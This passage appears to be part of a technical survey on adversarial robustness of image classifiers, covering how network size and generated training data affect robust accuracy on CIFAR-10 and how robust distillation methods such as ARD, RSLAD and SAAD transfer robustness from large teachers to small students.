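Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network of half the optimal size needs about 10% more training computation, while the rounded constants give 14%. Either increase is small for a network that then needs half as much computation each time it runs. The extra training computation rises steeply for smaller networks. At about a twentieth of the optimal size, roughly the ratio of MobileNetV2 to WideResNet-34-10, the extra loss from the smaller network is as large as the whole data term, so no amount of data can make up for it. The lower rows of the table are probably also optimistic, because they depend on small networks making full use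 of very large datasets.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the tradeoff between network size and number of training images on larger networks. The previous record for accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.69%, set by a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). For the same training computation, the scaling law gave an optimal size of about 79 million parameters. They trained a WideResNet-82-8 of that size, which reached 71.59%. Because this network was less than a third of the size, it could train on about 3.4 times as many images with the same computation.

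This comparison holds computation fixed but not data. It shows that the earlier network was larger than necessary, but size still matters. The study's largest network, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, also performed best, reaching 73.71% after training on 500 million images, including repeats. The networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained to test the law's recommendations all had at least 79 million parameters, so trading network size for data remains untested at the size of ResNet-18.

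### Attempts to beat the record

As of April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 73.71% network first. The closest competitor comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds an operation to that same network after training. The modified network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a version of the attack adapted to the added operation.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reported a higher figure after freezing the record network and replacing its final layer with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. Robust accuracy on a quarter of the test set rose from 74.1% to 76.4%. The typical examples depend partly on the network's own predictions, which can change abruptly and make gradients misleading. Wang therefore attacked two smoother stand-ins for the network and added the gradient-free Square Attack. These checks are sensible,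 but the result isn't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard, and another attack might still lower it.

Neither attempt involved a different network size. The basic training method has changed little. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still describes adversarial training on generated images as the state of the art. It adds a loss term that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of the image generator, and reports gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

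### ResNet-18 without a teacher

To judge what a teacher contributes, one needs to know how robust the same small network can become without one. Three groups with entries on RobustBench trained networks of about ResNet-18's size on generated images, alongside larger networks:

- Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, used 1 million images.
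- Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, used 10 million.
- Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used 100 million.

Their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack or a slightly stronger combination of attacks, were:

| Study | ResNet-18 size | Medium WideResNet | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
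| Rebuffi and colleagues | 56.66% | 60.73% (28-10) | 64.20% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 55.54% | 60.27% (34-10) | – |
| Gowal and colleagues | 58.50% | 63.38% (28-10) | 66.10% |

A network the size of ResNet-18 can therefore reach 55.5% to 58.5% robust accuracy without a teacher, which is higher than both the distilled ResNet-18 of Zi and colleagues (51.49%) and its WideResNet-34-10 teacher (53.08%).

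That comparison is unfair to distillation, because Zi and colleagues used only the 50,000 original images. The best ResNet-18 on the leaderboard trained without additional images is a closer match. It comes from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), which reached 52.48%, mainly through better augmentation (random changes to the training images). That is still a point above the distilled student, but the augmentation result is newer, and a student trained with the same augmentation might also do better.

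Extra data had a similar benefit on CIFAR-100. According to RobustBench, the ResNet-18-sized network of Rebuffi and colleagues reached 28.50% robust accuracy with 1 million generated images. A WideResNet-34-10 from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which has about four times as many parameters, reached 28.86% when trained on the original images alone.

A ResNet-18 could probably exceed 58.50% without a teacher. *Better Diffusion Models* trained a WideResNet-28-10 on 20 million images from a newer generator and reached 67.31%. This is 3.9 points more than Gowal and colleagues achieved with the same architecture and five times as many images, and also more than their WideResNet-70-16 reached. The leaderboard has no ResNet-18 trained with the newer recipe, but a similar gain would put one above 62%. Tests of whether distillation helps small networks should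 therefore compare the student with a baseline trained without a teacher on the same generated images.

### Data, training length and architecture

In each row of the last table, the larger network is more robust. The medium WideResNet is 4.1 to 4.9 points more robust than the ResNet-18-sized network, and the WideResNet-70-16 is about 7.5 points more robust in both studies that trained one. This is good evidence that larger networks do better under the same training recipe, but weaker evidence about how robust small networks can be, because a recipe developed for large networks may not suit small ones.

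The training recipe can matter as much as network size. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) also trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES on 20 million generated images, using the same type of generator as *Better Diffusion Models*. Its network reached 63.03% under AutoAttack, 4.3 points below the 67.31% on the leaderboard. This gap is as large as the usual one between a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10. Shorter training may partly explain it, since the weaker network trained for 400 epochs of 50,000 images each, or only 20 million images in total, counting repeats.

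Training length is especially hard to separate from the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues showed each image about once, so a network with 20 times as many images also had 20 times as much training, and their data term measures the combined effect of both. *Better Diffusion Models* kept the number of training steps per epoch the same regardless of how many generated images were available. In a run with 1 million generated images, each epoch contained 15,000 original images and 35,000 generated ones. For a fixed number of epochs, adding generated images therefore meant repeating each one less often, without training for longer. The two studies measure different things when they report the benefit of more data.

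Parameter count also doesn't capture differences in architecture. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-106-16, which is about 50% deeper than the WideResNet-70-16, and gained only 0.4 points. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the three smallest networks differ only in depth, while the larger ones also differ in width. ResNet-18 belongs to a different family. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' law, increasing the parameter count from that of ResNet-18 to that of WideResNet-70-16 should add 5.4 points, but the gain in the same-recipe comparisons is about 7.5. ResNet-18's design, underfitting or the older training recipes could explain the difference.

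A cleaner experiment would vary only network width, tune the training separately at each width, and continue training until robust accuracy on held-out images stopped improving. It would repeat this with several amounts of data. The results would show how robust networks of each size can become with ordinary labels, and would provide a fair baseline for distillation.

### ImageNet and other kinds of attack

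Singh, Croce and Hein found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) that larger networks generally have higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. The trend on CIFAR-10 is therefore not specific to small images, although no one has published as detailed a trade-off between network size and amount of data for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a fall of 13.4 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data. When the fit included both model size and data size, a tenfold increase in parameters was still associated with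 a fall of 12.5 points, compared with only about half a point for a tenfold increase in data.

These numbers are weak evidence about worst-case robustness, because none of the attacks used the network's gradients to find the most damaging perturbation. The attacks were colour changes, geometric masks laid over the picture, pasted objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. A model can perform well on blurred or masked images and still fail completely under a gradient-based attack such as PGD. Zimmerli and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

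The models also differ in design, training method and data quality. The DINOv2 family allows the cleanest comparison, because its models range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters but all learned from the same collection of images. Larger DINOv2 models were more robust too, and the largest had the lowest attack success rate of all 36 models, at 10.3%. Training directly on the attack also made a model of the same size much more robust. A ResNet-50 that Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned on masked images came close to human accuracy on the masks, while the original ResNet-50 failed even when the masks were faint.

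### Language models

Attacks on language models change the text of a prompt, so they have no equivalent of the pixel budget. Size alone is an unreliable defence here too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), cited by Zimmerli and colleagues, found that larger language models are not consistently more robust. Larger models do gain more from defensive training, but for models of a fixed size, extra computation currently helps the attacker more than the defender.

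Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, quantified that last pattern by reanalysing public data on text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models in many sizes. The adversarial training computation needed to push an attack's success rate below 10% grew with model size $N$ as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much computation. It needs only about 40% as many training examples, because each one takes roughly ten times as much computation to process.

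For compression, this relationship implies that a classifier with a tenth of the parameters would need about two and a half times as many adversarial examples to reach the same target, though each would take much less compute. This resembles the trade-off between model size and number of images on CIFAR-10, but the evidence is weaker because the training recipe varied with model size and the result covers only one family of models and one measure of robustness.

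Canale's survey of other work on language models also finds no single trend. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, one study found no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another found that among models trained on human feedback, with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, larger ones were harder to attack. A third found that larger models were easier to manipulate with long prompts full of harmful examples.

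## The measured gap between robust teachers and small distilled students

In distillation studies on CIFAR-10, students' robust accuracy has ranged from more than 30 points below the teacher's to 7 points above it. Most of that spread comes from differences in the teachers' accuracy. The best distilled ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 students in the two main comparisons score about 50% under AutoAttack, whether the teacher scored 53% or 74%. These studies usually train the student on only the 50,000 original images. A network of ResNet-18's size can reach 58.5% robust accuracy without a teacher if it trains on enough generated images.

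### The ARD loss

Goldblum and colleagues named their method Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD). With $T$ for the teacher's output probabilities and $S_\theta$ for the student's, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^\tau(x)\,\|\,S_\theta^\tau(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S_\theta^\tau(x),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation within the budget that most increases the student's cross-entropy on the true label $y$.

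The first term compares the student's output on the attacked image with the teacher's output on the clean one, which trains the student to match the teacher's clean-image output for any perturbation within the attack budget. The second term is the ordinary classification loss on clean images, and $\alpha$ balances the two. Goldblum and colleagues mostly used $\alpha = 1$, which removes the second term. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.95 raised a MobileNetV2 student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.6% to 84.7%, but cut its robust accuracy from 50.4% to 46.3%.

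The temperature $\tau$ divides a network's raw scores before they become probabilities. Raw scores of 6, 3 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of 95%, 5% and 0.2% at a temperature of 1, and 37%, 33% and 30% at a temperature of 30. A high temperature makes the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes count for more. It also shrinks the gradients, but the factor $\tau^2$ offsets this. Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. At 30, matching the probabilities comes close to matching the raw scores.

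One training step with $\alpha = 1$ goes as follows:

1. For each image in the batch, run ten steps of PGD against the current student, raising its cross-entropy on the true label.
2. Take the teacher's output for the clean image.
3. Compute the KL term between that output and the student's output on the attacked image, and adjust the student's weights to reduce it. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

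ARD uses the true label only in the attack. The teacher processes only clean images, so its outputs can be stored in advance, and ARD then takes no longer than plain adversarial training. Training a MobileNetV2 on one graphics card took 41 hours with either method.

Almost all of that training time is spent generating adversarial examples, but skipping them can greatly reduce robustness. A MobileNetV2 distilled from a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 on clean images alone took 5 hours to train and reached only 21.7% robust accuracy, compared with 50.4% for ARD.

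### The RSLAD loss

Zi and colleagues removed the true label altogether. They call a robust network's output probabilities "robust soft labels", and their method Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD):

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S_\theta(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

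The first term, which replaces ARD's classification term, trains the student to match the teacher on clean images. The second does the same on attacked images. The temperature is fixed at 1.

In each training step, the teacher first computes probabilities for the clean batch. Ten steps of PGD then change each image to push the student's probabilities as far as possible from the teacher's, and the weight update reduces both terms. The attack and the update therefore both use the teacher's probabilities as their target. In ARD they can conflict when the teacher misclassifies an image, because the attack pushes the student away from the true label while the update pulls it towards the teacher's wrong answer.

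Soft labels also change how confident the student has to be. Suppose the teacher gives a blurry picture of a frog a 70% chance of being a frog and a 20% chance of being a cat. Training on the soft label pushes the student towards 70% frog, whereas training on the true label pushes it towards 100% on every attacked version, however ambiguous.

Zi and colleagues tested the parts of RSLAD by swapping them into ARD, with a ResNet-18 student and 300 epochs of training. ARD alone scored 49.70% under AutoAttack. It scored 50.35% with RSLAD's attack, 49.94% with RSLAD's loss and 51.49% with both, so the two changes help more together than separately.

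The source of the soft labels made a larger difference. When Zi and colleagues took them from a teacher without adversarial training, the student's robust accuracy fell to 42.87%. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability from the true class to the others, gave 47.88%. The student therefore gains something from the teacher's robustness, and soft targets alone are not enough.

### One teacher, two students

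Zi and colleagues also compared the two methods with training that uses no separate teacher. These are their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at the best checkpoint. The distilled students learned from a WideResNet-34-10 that scores 53.08%.

| Training | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.83% | 46.32% |
| TRADES | 49.23% | 47.17% |
| ARD | 49.19% | 48.34% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 50.17% |

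ARD looks weaker here than in its original paper, where it beat plain adversarial training by 3.5 points for MobileNetV2 under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, its lead is 2.0 points over plain adversarial training and only 1.2 over TRADES. For ResNet-18, ARD does no better than TRADES. RSLAD beats TRADES by 2.3 points for ResNet-18 and 3.0 for MobileNetV2.

Nearly all of the remaining gap in robust accuracy between the ResNet-18 student and its teacher comes from the student's lower accuracy on clean images. The teacher classifies 84.92% of clean test images correctly and the student 83.38%, a difference of 1.5 points. Boundary error, the share of images that a network classifies correctly when clean but incorrectly under attack, is 31.8% for the teacher and 31.9% for the student. MobileNetV2 has nearly the same clean accuracy as ResNet-18 but a boundary error of 33.2%, so about half of its 2.9-point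 gap comes from lower resistance to attack.

### Stronger teachers

The teacher in those experiments was good for its time but is now far from the best. Lee and Chung took much stronger teachers from the RobustBench leaderboard, including the record network with 73.71% robust accuracy. That network has 366 million parameters, about 33 times as many as ResNet-18 and 160 times as many as MobileNetV2. They trained their best students with their own method, SAAD, which gives more weight to training images on which the teacher is less certain.

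The next table gives the three measures from the first section for these students and the earlier ones. In the rows from Goldblum and colleagues, the no-teacher baseline is plain adversarial training and the attack is PGD-20. In the other rows, the baseline is TRADES and the attack is AutoAttack.

| Study and dataset | Student | Teacher | Distilled | No teacher | Gap (points) | Share retained | Share of gap closed |
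|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 56.61% | 50.42% | 46.90% | 6.2 | 89% | 36% |
| Goldblum and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 28.36% | 27.64% | 22.80% | 0.7 | 97% | 87% |
| Zi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 53.08% | 51.49% | 49.23% | 1.6 | 97% | 59% |
| Zi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 53.08% | 50.17% | 47.17% | 2.9 | 95% | 51% |
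| Zi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 30.03% | 26.70% | 23.94% | 3.3 | 89% | 45% |
| Zi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 30.03% | 26.12% | 24.16% | 3.9 | 87% | 33% |
| Lee and Chung, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 73.71% | 50.34% | 46.46% | 23.4 | 68% | 14% |
| Lee and Chung, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 73.71% | 49.88% | 46.50% | 23.8 | 68% | 12% |
| Lee and Chung, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 42.66% | 27.58% | 22.32% | 15.1 | 65% | 26% |
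| Lee and Chung, Tiny-ImageNet | PreActResNet-18 | 31.30% | 23.42% | 13.33% | 7.9 | 75% | 56% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the share retained falls from 97% to 68% and the share of the gap closed from 59% to 14%. Both shares fall mainly because the teacher's robust accuracy rose by 20.6 points. The student gained almost nothing from that improvement, and its own robust accuracy barely changed, from 51.49% to 50.34%.

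Clean accuracy accounts for a smaller part of the gap here. The record network classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and its ResNet-18 student 84.27%. This difference accounts for 9.4 points of the 23.4-point gap, and additional boundary error accounts for the other 14.

SAAD also gives the most favourable result in this comparison. With RSLAD, the same teacher produced a ResNet-18 with 44.42% robust accuracy, 2 points below the network trained with TRADES and no teacher. This widened the gap to the teacher by about 7%.

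The pattern on CIFAR-100 is similar to that on CIFAR-10. Lee and Chung's teacher is 12.6 points more robust than the one Zi and colleagues used, but their ResNet-18 student is 0.9 points more robust than Zi and colleagues' student.

The results differ on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Distillation added 10 points of robust accuracy to a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, and closed more than half of the gap. Much of this gain probably comes from better classification in general, because clean accuracy also rose, from 42.1% with TRADES to 57.2%. The teacher was also comparatively small, a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million parameters. Even the weakest distillation method that Lee and Chung tried on this dataset beat TRADES by 4.4 points.

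### Two baselines for the same ResNet-18

Zi et al. and Lee and Chung each trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES on the original CIFAR-10 images and tested it with AutoAttack. Zi et al. reported 49.23% accuracy, and Lee and Chung reported 46.46%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since Lee and Chung averaged three runs with a standard deviation of 0.57 points.

The training schedule is a more likely cause. Zi and colleagues followed the original TRADES settings, and Rice and colleagues pointed out that the published TRADES result relied on early stopping. Lee and Chung trained every network for 200 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, which left 100 epochs for robust overfitting. They also used a larger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Neither paper varied these settings one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

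Their MobileNetV2 baselines are much closer, at 47.17% and 46.50%. This fits the same explanation if the smaller network overfits less. With plain adversarial training, Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 scored slightly below their MobileNetV2 (40.85% against 41.54%), although it has five times as many parameters.

How useful distillation looks depends heavily on the baseline. If a student trained without a teacher is taken to score 49.23%, Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 student closes 5% of the gap to its teacher instead of 14%. If that score is 46.46%, the student of Zi and colleagues closes 76% instead of 59%. With either choice of baseline, Lee and Chung's student closes a much smaller share of the gap.

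Even the 5% may be too high. SAAD averages the student's weights over the later epochs of training, which tends to reduce overfitting, while the TRADES baseline was apparently trained without averaging. Lee and Chung tested averaging on the distillation methods with another strong teacher, a WideResNet-28-10 at 63.38%. Averaging raised ARD's ResNet-18 student from 40.8% to 46.1% and RSLAD's from 40.6% to 46.6%. SAAD still did better, at 50.35%, so averaging doesn't explain its advantage over other distillation methods. But a TRADES network with averaged weights would be a fairer baseline, and probably a stronger one.

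### Students that beat their teachers

Some students are more robust than their teachers. Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into a new ResNet-18, and robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 44.46% to 51.21%. Doing the same with MobileNetV2 raised it from 46.90% to 47.95%.

This is possible because the student trains on attacks against itself, and its targets are the teacher's predictions on clean images, where the teacher is much more reliable than under attack. Those targets are also softer than the true labels the teacher learned from. Zi and colleagues saw the same effect with several small teachers and call it "robust underfitting", meaning that one round of adversarial training leaves a network less robust than its architecture allows, and that a second round with the first network as teacher recovers some of the difference.

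The choice of teacher checkpoint also affects how much the student overfits. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) distilled a network into a copy of itself twice, using a different checkpoint as the teacher each time. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the student overfitted less when the teacher was the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy, and more when it was the last, overfitted checkpoint. At least some of the benefit of self-distillation therefore comes from reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping also does.

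These results don't show that networks can be compressed without losing robustness. Distilling a ResNet-18 into a ResNet-18 involves no compression, and the teacher in that experiment was poor for its size. It was less robust than an adversarially trained MobileNetV2 with a fifth of its parameters, and its clean accuracy was only 76.5%. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training that scored 51.11% at its best checkpoint. The attack appears to be the same, since both papers report exactly 56.61% for the TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10. The self-distilled student, at 51.21%, was about as robust as this better-trained ResNet-18, which used no distillation.

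Training a larger and a smaller student with the same teacher and method shows how much robustness the smaller network loses. With the weak ResNet-18 as teacher, ARD produced a ResNet-18 with 51.21% robust accuracy and a MobileNetV2 with 50.22%, a loss of about one point. The smaller network lost 1.3 points in the RSLAD experiments. With SAAD, it lost 0.5 points under the record teacher and 2.1 under the WideResNet-28-10. These losses are small for a fivefold reduction in parameters. But ResNet-18 is itself small, and only the first comparison includes a student as large as its teacher, so the results don't show how much robustness is lost in going from a WideResNet to a ResNet-18.

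### Other recent students

*Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest AutoAttack score for a distilled ResNet-18 in this group of studies, 54.23%. Its method, AdaAD, runs both networks on the attacked image to search for the perturbation at which the student and teacher disagree most, then trains the student to match the teacher at that point. The paper's CIFAR-10 teachers score 51.79% and 57.71%, so the student retains at least 94% of its teacher's robustness. A ResNet-18 trained with better augmentation and no teacher reached 52.48%, 1.8 points below the distilled student.

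AdaAD takes a lot of compute because every step of the attack computes gradients through the teacher. With a ResNet-18 student, Lee and Chung measured 1.2 epochs per hour for AdaAD, 10.9 for RSLAD and 17.8 for ARD. AdaAD also needed almost six times as much memory.

Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, report results for two other students of a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. RSLAD raised the PGD-20 accuracy of MobileNetV3 (4.2 million parameters) to 50.5%, from 48.6% with TRADES. ResNet-50 (23.5 million parameters) scored 52.6% with or without a teacher. This suggests a teacher helps most when the student is much smaller, but the evidence covers only two networks and one fairly weak attack.

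The main contribution of *ProARD* is a way to train students of many sizes in one run. The students are parts of a large network, which shares its weights with them and acts as their teacher. Training starts with large students and gradually includes smaller ones. A search then picks the best student for a given amount of computation. For MobileNet-type networks, the selected student had 5.3 million parameters and scored 50.9%, about the same as the separately distilled MobileNetV3. Mousavi and colleagues estimate that producing students for 50 devices this way takes a sixtieth of the computation of distilling each one separately.

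Some recent results overstate robustness because they were measured with a weak attack. *CIARD* (2025) trains a MobileNetV2 with two teachers, one robust and one accurate on clean images, and reports 89.51% clean and 59.10% robust accuracy. The clean figure is 6 points higher than the RSLAD student's. The robust figure was measured under FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. The RSLAD MobileNetV2 scores nearly the same under FGSM, 59.06%, but only 50.17% under AutoAttack.

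The smallest student in these comparisons is MobileNetV2, with 2.3 million parameters. Microcontrollers often have room for only a few hundred thousand, and the results above are a poor guide to how much robustness a network of that size would keep. The results also cover only small images, and Lee and Chung say their findings need further study on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

### Unequal training data

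The 23-point gap on CIFAR-10 reflects differences in training data as well as size. The record network trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, most of them from a generative model. Its students trained on the 50,000 original images for 200 epochs, or 10 million images counting repeats. They can pick up some of what the teacher learned from the generated images, but only through the probabilities it assigns to those 50,000 originals.

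Small networks trained on generated images without a teacher help show how much the data matters. Gowal and colleagues trained one on 100 million generated images, and it reached 58.50%, 8.2 points above Lee and Chung's distilled ResNet-18, which has a similar number of parameters. The student's size can therefore explain at most 15.2 points of the 23.4-point gap. It may explain less, because a small network might do better still with a newer generator or a better training method. If such a network can exceed 62%, as results for larger networks suggest, size can explain less than 12 points.

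The same holds on CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-18-sized network trained without a teacher on 1 million generated images reached 28.50%. Lee and Chung's distilled student scored 27.58%, and its teacher comes from a study that also used generated images.

The small students' own results also suggest that data is the main limit. Without a teacher, Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 are almost equally robust, at 46.46% and 46.50%. If size were the main limit when training on 50,000 images, ResNet-18 should have done better, because it has five times as many parameters.

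Training both the student and its no-teacher baseline on the teacher's generated images would remove this difference. The gap between the teacher and the better of the two small networks would then be a fairer estimate of how much robustness compression removes.

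## Experiments that change the teacher and keep the student fixed

Robust teachers take a lot of compute to train, so it matters how much a small student gains from a better one. Several groups have tested this by training the same student with different teachers. A teacher needs some robustness to be useful, but the most robust teachers have often produced worse students than less robust ones, and sometimes worse than training with no teacher. It is harder to tell whether the teacher's size causes this, because large teachers usually differ from small ones in other ways.

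### Several teachers for a MobileNetV2

Goldblum and colleagues distilled several adversarially trained teachers into a MobileNetV2, either with ARD or on clean images only. These are the PGD-20 accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Teacher | Teacher | Student, ARD | Student, clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.46% | 50.22% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet-34-10, plain adversarial training | 45.75% | – | 5.46% |
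| MobileNetV2 | 46.90% | 47.95% | – |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 56.61% | 50.42% | 21.69% |

Under ARD, replacing the ResNet-18 teacher with the TRADES-trained WideResNet raised the teacher's robust accuracy by 12.2 points and the student's by 0.2. The MobileNetV2 teacher was more robust than the ResNet-18, but its student was 2.3 points worse than the ResNet-18's student.

The choice of teacher mattered far more when the student was trained only on clean images. The WideResNet with plain adversarial training was about as robust as the ResNet-18, but its student kept almost none of that robustness, even though it classified 92.49% of clean images correctly, 8 points more than its teacher. The teacher's size can't fully explain this, because the TRADES-trained WideResNet has the same architecture and its student kept four times as much robust accuracy.

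Teachers with no robustness make the student less robust than it would be without a teacher. With ARD, a MobileNetV2 student reached 44.61% robust accuracy with a non-robust ResNet-18 teacher and 42.51% with a non-robust WideResNet teacher, compared with 46.90% from adversarial training alone. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) removed differences in size by using ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, and varied how the teacher was trained. It also concludes that a teacher with too little robustness produces a weakly robust student.

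### Robust saturation

Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with each of six teachers. The teachers were three ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, and three larger WideResNets (34-10, 34-20 and 70-16). The student's AutoAttack accuracy rose with the size of the teacher up to WideResNet-34-10, then fell for the two largest. They named this problem robust saturation. They reported that the best teacher was about 4.5 times the size of the student, though the ratio is 4.1 using the parameter counts given earlier.

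The two largest teachers also came from another group's study, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, which had its own training recipe. Zi and colleagues used TRADES for the four smaller ones. Student robustness rose with teacher size across those four and began to fall when the recipe changed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of teacher size from that of the recipe.

### The capacity-gap explanation

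Zi and colleagues attribute the decline to the teacher's size, writing that the student gets worse once the teacher is "too complex for the student to learn".

The idea comes from ordinary distillation, which doesn't involve robustness. *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (2020) describes two earlier versions. Cho and Hariharan found that distillation fails when the student has too little capacity to mimic the teacher, so they stopped training the teacher early to make it easier to copy. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that a large difference in capacity between teacher and student can lower the student's accuracy, so they first distilled the teacher into a medium-sized "teacher assistant" and then distilled the assistant into the student.

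Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MMARD*, apply the same explanation to robustness and support it by comparing four teachers for a ResNet-18 student. All figures are AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10, and the last column is for their own method, MMARD.

| Teacher | Teacher | Student, ARD | Student, RSLAD | Student, MMARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.53% | 43.26% | 45.46% | 47.02% |
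| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | 44.73% | 46.45% | 47.76% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 53.26% | 40.63% | 42.66% | 47.13% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.48% | 39.25% | 40.14% | 47.43% |

ARD and RSLAD show the same rise and fall as before, but these students trained for only 50 epochs. A student trained for 300 epochs with RSLAD and the WideResNet-34-10 teacher reaches 51.49%, so the students in the table were far from fully trained.

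Their clean accuracy suggests that some students were further from fully trained than others. When the teacher changed from WideResNet-34-10 to WideResNet-70-16, the RSLAD student's robust accuracy fell by 6.3 points and its clean accuracy by 6.9, from 82.19% to 75.25%. Boundary error barely changed, so the student of the largest teacher was a worse classifier overall at that stage, and it might have caught up with more training.

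The teachers' training recipes probably differed here too. The teachers are public RobustBench models, and the WideResNet-34-20 has higher clean accuracy (88.70%) than the much larger WideResNet-70-16 (85.66%), which would be odd if both had been trained the same way.

*Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) reports a similar result for a student trained with two teachers, one accurate on clean images and one robust. A ResNet-18 student had the highest weighted average of clean and robust accuracy when each teacher was the smaller of the available options. The larger robust teacher was again a WideResNet-70-16 from a different study.

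### Fifteen teachers for one ResNet-18

In a much larger comparison, Lee and Chung distilled each of fifteen CIFAR-10 teachers from RobustBench into a ResNet-18 with six methods. The table compares the RSLAD students' accuracy under AutoAttack with the 46.46% that the same network reached with TRADES and no teacher.

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher | Student | Difference from TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
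| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% | −2.4 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 71.59% | 47.59% | +1.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 70.69% | 47.38% | +0.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 67.73% | 49.07% | +2.6 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 65.87% | 48.89% | +2.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% | +4.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% | −5.4 |
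| WideResNet-34-R | 68 million | 62.54% | 49.09% | +2.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 61.55% | 42.28% | −4.2 |
| WideResNet-34-15 | 109 million | 60.41% | 49.89% | +3.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 59.53% | 49.56% | +3.1 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 13 million | 58.50% | 46.61% | +0.2 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 185 million | 57.71% | 50.58% | +4.1 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% | +5.8 |
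| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.33% | −1.1 |

The best student came from the second-weakest teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 with 56.94% robust accuracy. The record network was 16.8 points more robust than that teacher, but its student was 8.1 points worse. The sharpest contrast was between two teachers of nearly equal robustness. A WideResNet-70-16 at 64.20% produced a student 4.5 points better than TRADES, while a WideResNet-28-10 at 63.38%, with about a seventh of the parameters, produced one 5.4 points worse than TRADES.

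Differences of this size aren't due to chance. Over three runs, the record network's student averaged 44.42% and the 63.38% teacher's student averaged 40.57%, with standard deviations below 0.4 points.

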